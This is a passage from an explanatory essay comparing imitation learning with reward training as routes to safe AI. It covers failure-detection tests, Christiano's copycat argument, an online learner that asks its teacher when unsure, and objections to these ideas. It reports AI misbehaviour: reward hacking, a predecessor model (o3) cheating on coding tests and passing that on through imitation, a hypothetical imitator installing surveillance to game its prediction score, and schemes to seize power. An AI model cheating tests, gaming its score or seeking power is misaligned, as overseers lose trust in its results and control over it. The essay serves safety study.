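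Suppose a model writes nine in ten of its correct solutions in one style and the rest in another. If every demonstration uses the rarer style, cloning pushes the model to use it always, a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, from the original model. A reward for correct answers is the same for both styles and can leave the model unchanged. In a small experiment, cloning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its targets were built to stay as close as possible to the original model. So a designer can reduce forgetting by choosing demonstrations that resemble what the model already does.

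### Which test finds which failure

| Failure | How it looks | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The reward rises but the task metric doesn't | A stricter scorer, impossible tasks, reading the attempts |
| Causal confusion | Accurate predictions, poor runs | Changing the suspected cue in a recording and checking whether the prediction changes |
| Copied fault | The policy fails where its teacher fails | Scoring the demonstrations on the task metric |
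| Manner without competence | People like the answers | Questions with checkable answers, outside the training topics |
| Forgetting | Good results on the new task | Repeating the tests for old tasks |

Faults are generally easier to find in an imitator than in a reward-trained system. An imitation-trained car that ignores pedestrians fails its first proper road test, because nothing in its training favoured behaviour that looks successful to the tester. Reward training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including mistakes the scorer doesn't detect, so running the same scorer again will not find them. The designer needs a measure that was not used in training, and it stops being an independent check once she trains on it.

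### The safety argument for imitation

This difference is the basis of an argument that imitation is safer. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls a system a copycat if it predicts what its user would do and then does it. A copycat is appealing because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it wouldn't attempt an elaborate scheme to seize power unless the user would. A reward-trained system may find a high-scoring plan that no person would have thought of, but a copycat's training doesn't favor such a plan.

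The slow robot shows why this promise is too strong, since a system that can't match a person exactly has to do something else. Christiano proposes a partial remedy in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. The person still has to complete the task, but she tries to do it in a way the machine could copy, while a classifier is trained to tell the two apart. In the block example, she would learn to stack slowly. Nobody trains the machine on outcomes, so the person does all the planning. The drawback is that the machine learns only what both can do in the same way. For example, if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine learns to do neither.

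### A learner that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replaced the informal promise with a theorem, for a learner that acts in the world without ever starting over. It keeps a list of possible models of its teacher, each with a probability based on what she has done so far. At each step it considers only the leading models, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

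$$P(\text{take } a \text{ unaided}) = \min_{\pi' \in \text{leading models}} \pi'(a \mid h)$$

where $h$ is everything that has happened so far. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the learner uses the remaining probability to ask the teacher. If one model says left 70% of the time and right 30%, and another says 50% for each, the learner goes left with probability 50%, right with 30%, and asks with 20%.

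As long as the true model of the teacher is among the leading models, the lowest probability they give an action can't be higher than the teacher's own. Including the steps on which she answers, the total probability of any action is at most $(1+\theta)$ times hers, where $\theta$ is the chance of asking, so an action she would never take has a probability of zero. If $\theta$ stays below 10%, no accident within ten steps is more than $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6, times as likely as it would be with her in control.

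In a simulated example, the teacher chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The learner started with about half a million possible models of her. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of 20 runs.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- One of the models on the list is exactly right.
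- The cut-off for leading models, $\alpha$, is well below the probability $w$ that the learner first gives the right one.
- The world responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it.
- The teacher is there to answer.

Cohen and colleagues consider the first assumption unrealistic in many settings and can't offer general guidance on setting $\alpha$. If $w$ is 1% and $\alpha$ is 0.01%, the right model has at least a 99% chance of staying among the top-ranked models.

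The general theorem also covers the early period, when the learner knows little and asks often. It shows that as an event becomes unlikely under the teacher, it must also become unlikely under the learner. But the bound is extremely loose. With those values and four actions, it falls below 100% for a single step only if the teacher's chance of causing the event is less than about one in $10^{92{,}000}$. The theorem supports designing a learner that asks when its models disagree, but nobody could use it to certify a particular robot.

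### Objections to the safety argument

To imitate a person's decisions well, a network may have to reproduce the planning behind them. Krueger argues in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that training could therefore produce an internal planner, which might have goals of its own. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject this and five related arguments that imitators of humans could cause extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation.

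They also consider an internal process that directs the network's attention to improve its predictions. Its choices have only affected later computation, so the simplest model of its situation covers only that computation and gives it no reason to plan for the outside world. This argument is about which explanations a learner will find simplest, and no experiments on advanced systems have confirmed it. It also assumes that the imitation is good. A weak or badly trained imitator could do harm without any plan.

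An imitator is scored on how well it predicts a person, so perhaps it could hack that score. In an online discussion, DanielFilan suggests that a system that acts while it learns could accept some bad predictions now to install surveillance that improves later ones. Ordinary cloning doesn't reward this, because the recordings are fixed and each prediction counts separately. Methods like GAIL, which train the policy on its future imitation score, are more vulnerable to this kind of hacking.

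A more immediate problem is that the demonstrations may come from a model that cheats. Suppose a developer trains a new model on its predecessor's successful coding runs, and 0.7% of all the predecessor's runs were cheats, as with o3. If every cheat passes the tests and half of the honest runs do, 1.4% of the training examples are cheats. On hard problems, where only 5% of honest runs pass, the share is 12%. The new model learns to cheat by imitating these examples, even though its training used no rewards.

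Rare errors can also be serious. A policy that causes a disaster in one episode out of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without one. The usual guarantees for cloning limit how often a policy departs from its teacher, or its average loss when no single loss can exceed some maximum. Neither guarantee helps much when the worst outcome is far worse than a failed task. An imitator's good average performance shouldn't be taken as evidence about its worst failures, and the same is true of reward-trained systems.

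Finally, a pure imitator may lose to its rivals, as the network trained on human Go games lost to AlphaGo Zero. Christiano himself calls falling back on some form of reward a sensible response to the limits of mimicry. Most developers do add reward training after imitation, and this quickly weakens the safety argument. In the earlier example of padded answers, a model that starts by padding 1% of its answers reaches 50% when $\lambda$ is about 0.026. A model that starts by padding one answer in a million reaches 50% when $\lambda$ is about 0.009. So even when the fault is 10,000 times rarer at the start, reward training only has to be about three times as strong to bring it to the same level.
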